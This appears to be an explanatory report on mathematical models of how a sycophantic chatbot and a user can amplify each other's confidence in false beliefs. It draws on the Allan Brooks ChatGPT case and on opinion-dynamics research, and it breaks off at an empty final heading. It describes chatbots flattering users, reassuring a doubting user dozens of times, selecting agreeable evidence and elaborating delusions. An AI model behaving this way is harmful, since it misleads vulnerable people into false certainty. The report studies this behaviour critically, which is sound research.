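# Feedback-loop models of belief amplification between a user and a chatbot

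## What the loop is and what its models describe

Feedback-loop models of belief amplification are equations and computer simulations of a conversation in which two parties raise each other's confidence in a claim. Usually one party is a person and the other is a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that writes its replies with a large language model. Researchers use these models to try to explain why some people leave long chatbot conversations certain of false claims.

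Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, was one of these people. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He spent 300 hours talking to it over 21 days and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed the transcript for The New York Times in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, which DT Next reprinted. They found that Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

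### Two claims that make a loop

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, call a conversation a delusional spiral when the user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising over the course of it. The usual explanation is that the chatbot validates what a user has said more strongly when the user's messages express more conviction, and that this validation raises the user's conviction. If only one of these claims were true, little would happen. A flattering chatbot does no harm to someone who ignores flattery, and a suggestible person may talk to an even-handed chatbot for weeks without becoming more deluded. If both are true, validation raises the user's conviction, and the user's next message then draws more validation.

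Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, named this combination bidirectional belief amplification. They posted the paper in July 2025, and *Nature Mental Health* published it in March 2026. In their account, developers train a chatbot towards replies that human raters prefer, and since people like to have their beliefs confirmed, the chatbot learns to confirm them. To the user, this looks like confident, objective support from a knowledgeable outsider, so the belief grows stronger. The user then brings the stronger belief back into the conversation, where it shapes the next reply.

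The title compares the process to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The comparison has limits. By a chatbot's "belief", Dohnány and colleagues mean only its capacity to play the role of someone who has beliefs. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, add that a chatbot's validation often reflects the user's own views rather than a wider consensus. A friend who agrees may be drawing on their own observations, whereas a chatbot may only be rephrasing the user's opinion. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist, calls the result "a sort of echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

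Bidirectional amplification is a hypothesis. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common the process is. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose a similar "amplification spiral" in *Characterizing the spiral* and want case reports and prospective studies to test it. They cite OpenAI's figure that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, about half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people with such signs whatever the cause, so it cannot measure how often the loop occurs.

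The causation may also run the other way. Morrin and colleagues point out that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of a delusion already under way, perhaps a search for reassurance in a world that has started to feel frightening. The Brooks case does not settle the question. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use significant, but his own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some support for the loop, having found a pattern consistent with it in the chat logs of 19 people.

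### The terms

Conviction is how strongly a party holds a claim. It comes in degrees, so a feedback-loop model can treat it as a number. Expressed conviction is the part that shows in a party's messages, and it is all the other party sees. It can differ from private conviction. For example, someone who privately thinks an idea has a 60% chance of being right may type "I'm sure". *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring how chatbots defer to users, cites earlier findings that phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" can significantly alter a language model's output.

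Validation is a reply that supports the claim just made, and Brooks received several kinds of it. When he remarked that current methods for modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called the observation "incredibly insightful". When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. This was validation by selected evidence, because the list left out the far larger number of people without degrees whose revolutionary theories came to nothing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) formally models this kind of validation as a chatbot that draws its examples from the world as the user supposes it to be, so the examples tend to fit the supposition whether or not it is true.

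Such replies come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to validate what a user says whether or not it is true. A single validating reply is not evidence of sycophancy, since the user may be right. For factual questions, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief by more than its value as evidence justifies. How much movement is justified is often unclear. A user who sounds certain sometimes does know better, and according to the paper, the weight a chatbot should give to stated confidence depends on the role we want it to play and on the stakes. The first half of the loop, in which the chatbot responds to a confident user, is therefore not a malfunction in itself, and the dispute is over how much response is reasonable. The paper also separates factual sycophancy from excessive praise of a user's work and excessive approval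 of a user's moral views or personal judgments, because a remedy for one may not cure the others.

### How sure, and of what

The claims in the Brooks conversation clearly grew more extreme, meaning that their content moved further from ordinary belief. The conversation began with the idea that numbers can "emerge" over time, and within weeks the same idea was supposed to crack encryption, let Brooks talk to animals through "sound resonance", and power a levitation machine. The word "conviction" does not capture this growth, because Hill and Freedman could not measure how sure Brooks was at each stage, and his constant requests for reassurance suggest that his confidence wavered.

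A user's confidence in a claim and the extremity of that claim can change separately. Suppose a user gives the claim "my formula breaks standard encryption" a probability of 0.5 on Monday and 0.99 on Friday. The user has become more confident in the same claim. Now suppose the user instead gives a probability of 0.73 to "my formula describes numbers in a new way" on Monday, to "my formula breaks standard encryption" on Wednesday, and to "my formula can power a levitation machine" on Friday. The user's confidence has stayed the same, but by Friday the user is much further from anything that other people believe.

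Augustin and colleagues separate two chatbot habits that match this difference. A sycophantic chatbot validates a belief without testing it against reality. A chatbot engaged in what they call hyperpersonalized generation supplies new content fitted to the user's history and ideas. In one case they describe, a man asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT validated his suspicion by replying "I agree 100%", then elaborated on it by claiming to find references on the receipt to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

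Most models of the loop represent only how confident the user is in a claim. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the user considers one fixed statement, which is either true or false. The user starts at 50% confidence, and a catastrophic spiral occurs if confidence in the false answer reaches 99%. Such a model can partly capture a change in what the user believes by treating it as a change in confidence. Our second user would have found the levitation claim absurd on Monday, so confidence in that claim rose steeply by Friday. But a modeller would have had to choose that claim in advance, whereas the user and chatbot in a real conversation make up the story as they go. A proof that confidence levels off in such a model therefore does not show that the story will stop escalating.

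### Measuring conviction in log-odds

Many models measure confidence in log-odds because probability is awkward for adding up evidence. The same piece of evidence changes a probability a lot near 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The odds of a claim with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
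| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.73 adds one unit of log-odds, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 units, although the second increase is only nine percentage points. Claims that a person thinks unlikely have negative log-odds, so a probability of 0.1 is about −2.2. The scale has no upper or lower limit.

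The advantage of log-odds is that independent pieces of evidence add. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a single report that favours an answer is one and a half times as likely if that answer is correct. From that figure, it follows that each report adds 0.41 to the log-odds for a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial. A user who starts undecided becomes more than 99% confident in an answer once the reports favouring it outnumber those against it by twelve. This confidence is justified only if the reports are independent. If twelve reports all repeat one observation, they justify only 60% confidence.

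Researchers use the same scale for the chatbot's side. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, asks a model a question in the abstract, then with a belief attributed to a third party, then with the belief attributed to the user, and records the change in log-odds from one version to the next. The third-party version is a control that separates the effect of mentioning a belief from the effect of attributing it to the user.

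### Feedback and loop gain

Engineers call feedback positive when a change travels round a loop and comes back as a further change in the same direction, whether or not the result is good. Feedback is negative when the loop counteracts the change, as when a room warms up and the thermostat cuts the heating. A sycophantic chatbot supplies positive feedback, while one that grew more critical as its user grew more certain would supply negative feedback.

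Positive feedback between a user and a chatbot produces a runaway belief, rather than a passing enthusiasm, only if the loop gain is greater than one. The loop gain is the product of the two parties' responses to each other, and discussions of chatbots and delusion often overlook it. As an invented example, suppose the chatbot's support rises by 0.5 for every unit rise in the user's expressed conviction, and the user's conviction rises by 0.8 for every unit of support. The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a good night's sleep or a stray compliment then raises the user's conviction by one unit, that rise comes back as 0.4, then 0.16, then 0.06, and dies out. If the chatbot is more responsive and its support rises by 1.5 instead of 0.5, the gain is 1.2. The same initial rise comes back as 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.73, and keeps growing until something stops it. In both cases the chatbot is sycophantic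 and the user is open to flattery.

That threshold assumes that the effect of each reply fades unless the next one renews it. If a user instead adds every reply to a running total, their conviction will keep growing at a much lower gain. Every model therefore has to include an assumption about how much conviction carries over from one message to the next, which an experiment with a single exchange cannot measure.

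### What a model of the loop should settle

A model should first predict whether a small belief will grow. Brooks's spiral started from a sceptical aside about physics. Plenty of people must make such remarks to chatbots and soon forget them, so a useful model has to explain whether the difference was the chatbot's sycophancy, the user's trust, the length of the conversation, or luck.

Conviction might stop growing at mild enthusiasm, or it might grow until the user is ready to act on it, as Brooks did when he wrote to the National Security Agency.

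It is harder to tell whether a spiral can be reversed. Brooks had contacted one expert after another, and WAER (2026) reports that he became less certain when no one responded. He then described the whole discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and he stopped believing in it. But when Hill and Freedman gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the conversation and had them write the next reply, both validated Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's scepticism seems to have depended on not having seen the earlier conversation. A feedback-loop model should show whether one outside challenge is enough to reverse a spiral, or whether the user's conviction would return once the old conversation resumed.

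The user does not have to be human. Both claims describe how one party's messages change in response to the other's, and neither requires the user to have a mind. Dohnány and colleagues relied on this when they simulated the loop with the language model GPT-4o-mini in both roles. If the substitution is valid, the same equations should also cover two chatbots talking to each other. It is valid only if a language model responds to validation roughly as a person does, which has to be measured.

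## Why models that average opinions cannot produce a spiral

Opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people change one another's opinions, is an obvious source of equations for describing a user and a chatbot. Its classic models assume that people move towards the opinions they hear, which Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) call assimilation in their review of the field, *Opinion dynamics*. Assimilation alone cannot produce a delusional spiral, whatever the model's parameter values.

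These models represent an opinion as a number on a fixed scale. Here the number is the user's conviction or the chatbot's expressed conviction, measured as a probability. Neutral is 0.5. In this field, an opinion is more extreme the further it is from neutral, so someone can hold an extreme opinion about an ordinary claim.

### Three ways to average

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that people revise an opinion by taking a weighted average of their own view and the views of those they listen to. For a user with opinion *u* and a chatbot with opinion *c*, the rule is:

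next *u* = (1 − *a*) × *u* + *a* × *c*

next *c* = (1 − *d*) × *c* + *d* × *u*

Here *a* is the weight the user gives the chatbot's opinion, and *d* is the weight the chatbot gives the user's. Suppose the user starts at 0.80 and the chatbot at 0.40, with *a* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5. After one exchange they are at 0.68 and 0.60, after two at 0.656 and 0.64, and they converge on 0.65. Sycophancy in this model is a large *d*. A chatbot with *d* = 1 simply repeats the user's last opinion, and the two then converge on 0.71. This sycophancy moves the final opinion closer to the user's starting one, but the user still ends up less sure than before the conversation.

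DeGroot's rule has an obvious fault, which is that nearly everyone ends up agreeing. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen repaired it in 1990 by adding stubbornness. In their model each party keeps returning to the opinion it started with:

next opinion = *g* × starting opinion + (1 − *g*) × DeGroot average

With the same weights as before, a user with stubbornness *g* = 0.5 and a chatbot with *g* = 0.2 settle at 0.76 and 0.64 and never agree. If the chatbot has no stubbornness, both settle at 0.80, which was the user's original opinion. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) repeats an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The person who starts at 75 listens to nobody, and the person who starts at 85 comes down by ten points.

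Hegselmann and Krause's own model, bounded confidence, assumes that people ignore views too far from their own. In each exchange, each party moves to the unweighted average of its own opinion and all others within a distance ε of it. Suppose the user starts at 0.80 with an ε of 0.3, and the chatbot starts at 0.40 with an ε of 0.5. They are 0.4 apart, so in the first exchange the user ignores the chatbot, while the chatbot moves halfway, to 0.60. The chatbot is now within the user's ε, and both move to 0.70 in the next exchange. If both had an ε of 0.3, neither would ever move. In larger groups the result depends heavily on ε. Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people with random starting opinions between 0 and 1, and the same starting opinions ended in two camps when ε was 0.15 and in consensus when it was 0.25.

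### The proof

A conversation cannot escalate in any of these models, because neither party's opinion can rise above *M*, the higher of the two starting opinions. Under DeGroot's rule, each party's next opinion is an average of the two current opinions, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If neither current opinion exceeds *M*, their average cannot exceed it either, so the bound holds after every exchange. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also averages in the starting opinions, which do not exceed *M*. Bounded-confidence models let the weights change as the opinions change, but the weights are still non-negative and add up to one.

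The same argument in reverse shows that neither party can fall below the lower starting opinion. Both therefore stay between the two starting opinions. The most extreme point in any interval is one of its ends, so neither party can end up more extreme than the more extreme of the two was at the start. This holds however strongly the parties influence each other, and also if they average log-odds. Hegselmann and Krause also tried listeners who are more open to opinions above their own than to those below. The group then drifts upwards, but never past its highest starting opinion.

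Averaging can still raise a user's conviction if the chatbot starts the conversation more certain than the user. For example, a chatbot built to promote a claim could pull an undecided user most of the way to certainty. But a sycophantic chatbot has no conviction of its own and adopts the user's. If both start at 0.60, every averaging model keeps them there.

In conversations that Dohnány and colleagues simulated between a user and a chatbot, each party's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message. This result alone does not show a spiral, because two parties who merely average their opinions also influence each other and would produce the same pattern. Averaging cannot raise paranoia above both starting levels, so the rise over the whole conversation is better evidence of a spiral.

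Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved that DeGroot's averaging never increases disagreement in a social network, even if people talk almost exclusively to those who already agree with them. They measure disagreement as the sum of squared differences between connected people's opinions, each weighted by the strength of the connection. The theorem counts against the popular idea that echo chambers radicalise people simply by keeping other views out. It has little bearing on chatbots, however, because disagreement does not measure how extreme opinions are. A user and a chatbot who have pushed each other's opinions up to 0.99 do not disagree at all. Starnini and colleagues distinguish extremeness from polarization for this reason, and in their terms a spiral is an "extreme consensus".

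Averaging has some experimental support. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) cites experiments, both face to face and online, in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion than before it. But psychologists have also long known of group polarization, in which the members of a group that already leans one way all become more extreme in that direction after deliberating. The two findings are compatible because a group's opinions can converge and become more extreme at the same time, but an averaging model can reproduce only the convergence.

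### Biased assimilation

Something has to be added, and psychology offers a candidate. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed people with opposing views the same inconclusive evidence. One might expect such evidence to moderate everybody. Instead both sides became more extreme, because people accepted the findings that suited them and picked holes in the rest. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and Dandekar and colleagues wrote a formula for it. For a listener with opinion *x* and a source with opinion *s*:

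next *x* = (*w x* + *x*ᵇ *s*) / (*w* + *x*ᵇ *s* + (1 − *x*)ᵇ (1 − *s*))

The self-weight *w* measures how firmly the listener holds the present opinion *x*, relative to a weight of 1 for the source. The source gives support *s* for the claim and 1 − *s* against it. The listener multiplies the support for the claim by *x*ᵇ and the support against it by (1 − *x*)ᵇ, where *b* is the bias exponent. If *b* is 0, both multipliers are 1 and the formula reduces to DeGroot's average. If *b* is 1, a listener at 0.80 gives support for the claim four times the weight of support against it.

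The formula from Dandekar and colleagues also covers a source that repeats the listener's own opinion, a case they did not study. The figures below are this report's own calculations. If the chatbot returns the user's opinion unchanged (*s* = *x*) and the self-weight is 1, a user at 0.60 with a bias exponent of 0 stays at 0.60. With a bias exponent of 1, the next opinion is (0.60 + 0.36) / (1 + 0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.63. The chatbot then returns 0.63, and the user moves to 0.67, then to 0.72, and passes 0.99 at the eleventh exchange. Repeating a biased user's opinion is therefore enough to strengthen it, without exaggeration or new arguments. A user with the same bias who starts at 0.40 becomes steadily surer that the claim is false.

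The same formula shows how much it matters whether the source responds to the listener. Dandekar and colleagues proved that with a source whose opinion never changes, such as a newspaper, the listener moves to an extreme only if the bias is strong. If *b* is below 1, the listener settles at a stable opinion. For example, a listener with a bias exponent of 0.5 and a source fixed at 0.60 ends at 0.69, somewhat surer than the source. If the source instead mirrors the listener's opinion, there is no such stable point. The change in *x* then has the same sign as *x*ᵇ − (1 − *x*)ᵇ, which is positive for any opinion above 0.5 and any *b* above 0. Even a very slight bias therefore leads to certainty, though slowly. With an exponent of 0.1, the first exchange moves the listener from 0.600 to just 0.605.

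A theorem about networks supports the same conclusion. Dandekar and colleagues considered two equally large groups with opposite opinions, whose members are *h* times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The groups reach a neutral consensus if the bias exponent is below 2 / (*h* + 1), which is 0.5 when *h* = 3. This threshold falls towards zero as contact between the groups decreases, and the limiting case is a user who talks only to a chatbot that mirrors their opinions.

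A listener with a strong bias can grow more convinced of a claim even when the source is sceptical. With a bias exponent of 2 and a source fixed at 0.40, the threshold is a starting belief of 0.60. A listener who starts at 0.65 moves towards certainty although the source leans against the claim throughout, while one who starts at 0.55 gives the claim up. If real users were anything like this, mild pushback from a chatbot would help those who are unsure but not those who are already fairly convinced.

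How far to trust these results depends on whether people become surer when they hear their own opinion back, and modellers disagree about that. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, think they do not. They cite findings from social psychology that opinions very close to or very far from people's own hardly persuade them, and their model requires that an identical opinion changes nothing. Their listener averages the two opinions and then pulls the result back towards the original view. This listener is biased but still always ends up between the two opinions when the claim is simply true or false, so bias alone does not remove the limit that averaging imposes. The listener can pass that limit only by treating agreement as a reason to be surer. Starnini and colleagues call this kind of response directional updating, in which a message in favour of a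 claim pushes the listener further in favour, even if the listener already agreed with it. Of the three basic mechanisms they compare, it is the only one under which people can strengthen their beliefs by hearing their own views.

### The recommender as an older relative

Before chatbots, the software that responded to people's opinions was the recommender system, which picks articles or videos to show someone. Dandekar and colleagues compared three simplified recommenders that suggest red or blue books to people who own some of each. Two pick a book at random from the user's shelf and suggest something similar. They make the collection more lopsided only if the user is biased and tends to turn down books of the colour they own less of. The third always suggests the single book most relevant to the user. It makes the collection more lopsided even if the user accepts both colours just as readily,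 since the best match for someone with 60% red books is always red.

Rossi and colleagues went further and followed one user and one recommender through many rounds of mutual influence. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) counts theirs among the first models to do so. Opinions in it run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, and every article is either wholly in favour (+1) or wholly against (−1). The user follows a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule:

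next opinion = α × starting opinion + β × current opinion + γ × article's position

The three weights add up to one. The user prefers agreeable headlines, so a user with an opinion of 0.30 clicks on 65% of favourable articles and 35% of unfavourable ones. The recommender tracks the click rate for each side, and shows articles from the side with the better rate 95% of the time and from the other side 5% of the time.

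Rossi and colleagues derived a formula for such a user's average final opinion. For a user who starts at 0.30, with weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15 (values from their simulations), the formula gives 0.60 if the recommender settles on favourable articles and 0.15 if the articles are random. The same user may also finish at −0.30, on the other side of the question, if early clicks happen to steer the recommender towards unfavourable articles. The user clicks on 77% of the articles in the favourable case and 50% when they are random. If the recommender instead showed the less popular side a quarter of the time, the final opinion would be more moderate, at 0.40, but the click rate would fall to 60%.

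This user only averages opinions, yet moves from 0.30 to 0.60. That is consistent with the proof because the articles, at +1 and −1, are more extreme than the user from the start. The user's opinion can never become more extreme than the articles, however long the process runs. Rossi and colleagues let the user take in every headline without bias so that any distortion would have to come from the recommender's selection. Once the recommender has settled on a side, it shows the same mixture of articles to a user at 0.2 as to a user at 0.9, so the articles do not become more extreme as the user's opinion does. Rossi and colleagues point out that their model leaves out friends and every other influence, and they cite studies of Facebook in which people's social connections filtered political content more than the algorithm did.

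A chatbot has neither of these restrictions. It writes new material in response to the user, whereas a recommender can only choose from what people have already published. No recommender could have shown Allan Brooks an article praising his new mathematics, because nobody had written one. A chatbot also reads the user's sentences instead of counting clicks, so it can respond to the user's reasons and apparent certainty, and it can restate a claim better than the user did.

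Some recent models of personal assistants still use the averaging rule. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, agree that assistants pose a different kind of risk from recommenders because they generate information and put it in context. In their model, the assistant's estimate of its user's values drifts towards the user's current values, while the user's values drift towards the estimate. These two terms are DeGroot's rule for two parties. The estimate lags behind, so it pulls the user back towards earlier values while society moves on. The user gets stuck, and keeps trusting the assistant because the two still agree. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. It could be a serious problem, but it is close to the opposite of a spiral, in which the user moves quickly to new values.

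### What later models add

Models that do produce a spiral have to drop at least one assumption of the proof, and they do it in three ways.

Some models let the user double-count the chatbot's agreement. Averaging weights add up to one, so any weight the user gives the chatbot's opinion is taken from the user's own. A user who keeps the old conviction in full and adds the chatbot's agreement as if it were independent evidence doesn't face this limit. Allahverdyan and Galstyan noticed that a listener who repeatedly applies Bayes' rule to one unchanging opinion becomes certain. They took this as a reason to reject the rule as a description of persuasion, but it makes the rule a promising start for modelling delusional spirals. The biased-assimilation formula contains the same mechanism. With a self-weight of 0 and a bias exponent of 1, it multiplies the listener's odds by the source's odds,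 which amounts to adding their log-odds. A chatbot that mirrors the user's opinion then moves the user from 0.60 to 0.69 in one exchange. Golub and Jackson (2007) acknowledge in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that DeGroot's listeners also fail to discount repeated information, a failing known as persuasion bias. Under averaging, though, repetition can only give some people too much influence over the final opinion, and cannot make that opinion more extreme than all the opinions that went into it.

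Other models change what the chatbot sends. The proof assumes that each party hears the other's opinion, but a chatbot can instead send selected evidence, which can point well beyond either party's opinion, as the articles at +1 did. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot picks whichever reply will most increase the user's belief in what the user has just said. It does not favor any particular answer, and would support the opposite claim if the user made it in the next round. Unlike biased assimilation, this mechanism does not depend on a flaw in the listener. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* adds that this kind of selection misleads even an unbiased reasoner who believes that the examples are a fair sample.

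The remaining approach is to let the responses amplify. Suppose both parties average their log-odds in equal parts, but every message overstates its sender's log-odds by a fifth. Two parties who start at 0.60 then multiply their log-odds by 1.1 at each exchange, and after ten exchanges both are at 0.74. Something similar happens with real language models, because their messages do not exactly express the beliefs behind them. According to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), these distortions build up under DeGroot averaging into a confident but wrong consensus, while Friedkin–Johnsen stubbornness absorbs most of the error. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a similar build-up among people whose messages to one another pass through a biased AI system. Without a limit, an overstatement of a fifth would increase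 log-odds indefinitely. Models of this type therefore add saturation, which weakens the response as it nears its limit and is already included in some models of echo chambers. The final level of conviction depends on where the weakening begins.

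## Counting an echoed claim as new evidence

A user who adds the chatbot's agreement to their existing reasons becomes surer, and can end up more convinced than either was at the start, which averaging the two opinions would not allow. If the chatbot was only repeating the user, the increase is unjustified. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this mistake persuasion bias, meaning that people fail to account for possible repetition in the information they receive. They studied networks of people rather than pairs, and derived that a person's influence on a group depends on being well connected as well as on being accurate. A well-connected person's view reaches the same listener by several routes, and the listener counts it each time.

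### Persuasion bias and its neighbours

Correlation neglect is the more general mistake of treating overlapping sources as independent. Someone who counts two newspaper reports as separate confirmations makes this mistake if both are based on the same press agency story, even if neither newspaper copied the other. Persuasion bias is an extreme case, in which the listener makes no allowance for overlap. In a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, the overlap may be total, because the chatbot has nothing to go on except what the user typed.

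Persuasion bias differs from confirmation bias, the preference for agreeable evidence that drives biased assimilation. A user with only persuasion bias would double-count a repeated criticism as readily as a repeated compliment. Such a user spirals only because a sycophantic chatbot offers so few criticisms.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a statement more believable because one has encountered it before. It works through familiarity, without any reasoning about who said what, so reminding people where a statement came from may not remove it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding that when one person repeats an opinion, it can sound as if many people hold it, even to listeners who know they are hearing the same person. If long chatbot conversations affect people this way, labeling a claim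 "you told me this earlier" would help less than it would if the problem were a mistake in reasoning.

### How badly people double-count

Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for this mistake directly. They asked 140 people, mostly students in Bonn, to guess the number of items in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. In one condition, participants saw all four estimates and could simply average them. In the other, they saw A's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with one of the others. Participants knew how the reports were calculated, and could recover each hidden estimate by doubling the report and subtracting A's estimate.

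In one task the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Participants in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those numbers gives 9.88, because A's high estimate of 12 is part of all of them. The median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second, about two thirds of the way from the correct answer of 7.75 to the fully naive answer of 9.88. When A's estimate was low, the error was downwards. In one such task, with a true number of 46,422, the median was 38,889 in the first group and 30,054 in the second. The two groups differed significantly in the expected direction in nine of the ten tasks, although in some the median moved only a fifth of the way towards the naive answer.

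Raising the maximum payment from 10 to 30 euros left the answers unchanged, which suggests that participants were not merely saving effort. Enke and Zimmermann score each person from 0 (fully rational) to 1 (fully naive) in the online appendix to a later version of *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. The median score was 0.68 when reports overlapped and 0.05 when they did not. It was 0.69 among people who also traded assets based on their estimates and learned the true number after every round.

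Participants varied considerably around these medians. A statistical model with two types of participant puts 17% of them close to perfect reasoning and the rest at about 0.79. In a simpler version of the task, the median dropped to 0.00. It is hard to know which version a chatbot conversation resembles. The user has only one other party to keep track of, which should make the tracking easy, but has no diagram showing which of the chatbot's sentences began as the user's own.

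Enke and Zimmermann also offer an explanation of group polarization, which averaging models cannot reproduce. In the classic experiments, all members of a group often receive the same information. If each member then treats the others' opinions as independent signals, the group counts that information several times and shifts its opinion further than the information justifies.

### What an echo adds up to

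A short formula, which is this report's own calculation, shows what double-counting does once the echo can return more than once. Suppose the user has evidence for a claim worth *e* in log-odds. The chatbot has no information of its own and returns the user's conviction multiplied by a weight *w*₁. The user multiplies that echo by a second weight, *w*₂, and adds it to the original evidence:

next conviction = *e* + *w*₁ × *w*₂ × current conviction

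Here *w*₁ measures the chatbot's sycophancy and *w*₂ measures the user's persuasion bias. A user who recognised the echo for what it was would set *w*₂ to zero and stay at *e*. Otherwise the first echo contains the user's evidence, the second contains the evidence plus the first echo, and so on. Each pass adds a smaller copy of the same evidence as long as *w*₁ × *w*₂ is below 1, and conviction settles at:

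*e* / (1 − *w*₁ × *w*₂)

With *e* = 0.5, the user's evidence justifies a probability of 62%. The table gives the result when both weights are equal.

| Each weight | Product | Conviction settles at (log-odds) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.63 | 93% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 5.13 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 1 | no limit | approaches 100% |

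The product of the weights is the loop gain, and most of the damage happens as it gets close to 1. Two users whose weights differ by 0.2 may end up mildly interested or nearly certain, and an observer who saw only their first few messages would have trouble telling them apart. At a product of exactly 1, conviction rises by 0.5 at every exchange and passes 99% at the ninth. (With more than two parties, the limit depends on the whole matrix of how much each trusts the others.)

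The median score of 0.68 from the Bonn experiments could serve as a rough estimate of *w*₂ for real users. A chatbot that mirrored the user perfectly, with *w*₁ = 1, would then take the user from 62% to at most 83%. To remove that limit, the chatbot would have to overstate the user's log-odds by nearly half. This estimate should carry little weight because the score comes from a task about counting items rather than from beliefs people care about, but it suggests that an ordinary amount of double-counting leads to certainty only if the chatbot exaggerates.

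That conclusion also assumes that each echo replaces the one before it. If the user adds each echo to a running total instead, their confidence has no limit short of certainty at any positive weights. With both weights at 0.7, confidence levels off at 73% when echoes replace each other, but passes 99% at the sixth exchange when they accumulate. People presumably do something in between, forgetting some echoes and keeping others.

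### New examples that fit the old idea

A chatbot usually adds examples, analogies and cases to what the user has said, and these look like new evidence because the user has not seen them before. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves that such examples can provide no more evidence than repeating the user's claim would, even if they are all true.

In the analysis, the user forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and shares it with the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its next example from the real world. After enough such examples, a user who follows Bayes' rule favours whichever available hypothesis best predicts what the world produces. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its next example from the world as the user's hypothesis describes it. The user is unaware of this and updates as if the example came from the real world.

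In an invented example, a user wants to know whether most residents of a town favour a new road. Either 70% of them favour it (hypothesis A) or 30% do (hypothesis B), and the user starts out 60% confident in A. The user tells the chatbot this and asks what individual residents think. A chatbot that takes A for granted reports a resident in favour 70% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. Each report of a resident in favour adds 0.85 to the user's log-odds for A, and each report of one against subtracts 0.85, so the average gain is 0.34 per report. After about a dozen reports, the user is more than 99% confident in A. If the user had started out 60% confident in B, about a dozen reports would have made them just as sure of B.

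The proof covers many such users and assumes that they state hypotheses in proportion to their probability, so that out of 100 users who give A a 60% probability, 60 state A and 40 state B. Each kind of example then turns up among them exactly as often as they expected, so the examples cannot shift the average belief. Every user ends up certain, roughly 60 of A and 40 of B, but the average belief in A is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing about the town.

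The change in average belief depends on how users choose which hypothesis to state. If all 100 stated the likelier one, as people may well do, all 100 would become certain of A and the average would rise too, even though nobody had learned anything new about the town. Individual users grow more certain under either assumption, and this is the part of the argument that bears on delusional spirals.

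### The 2-4-6 experiment

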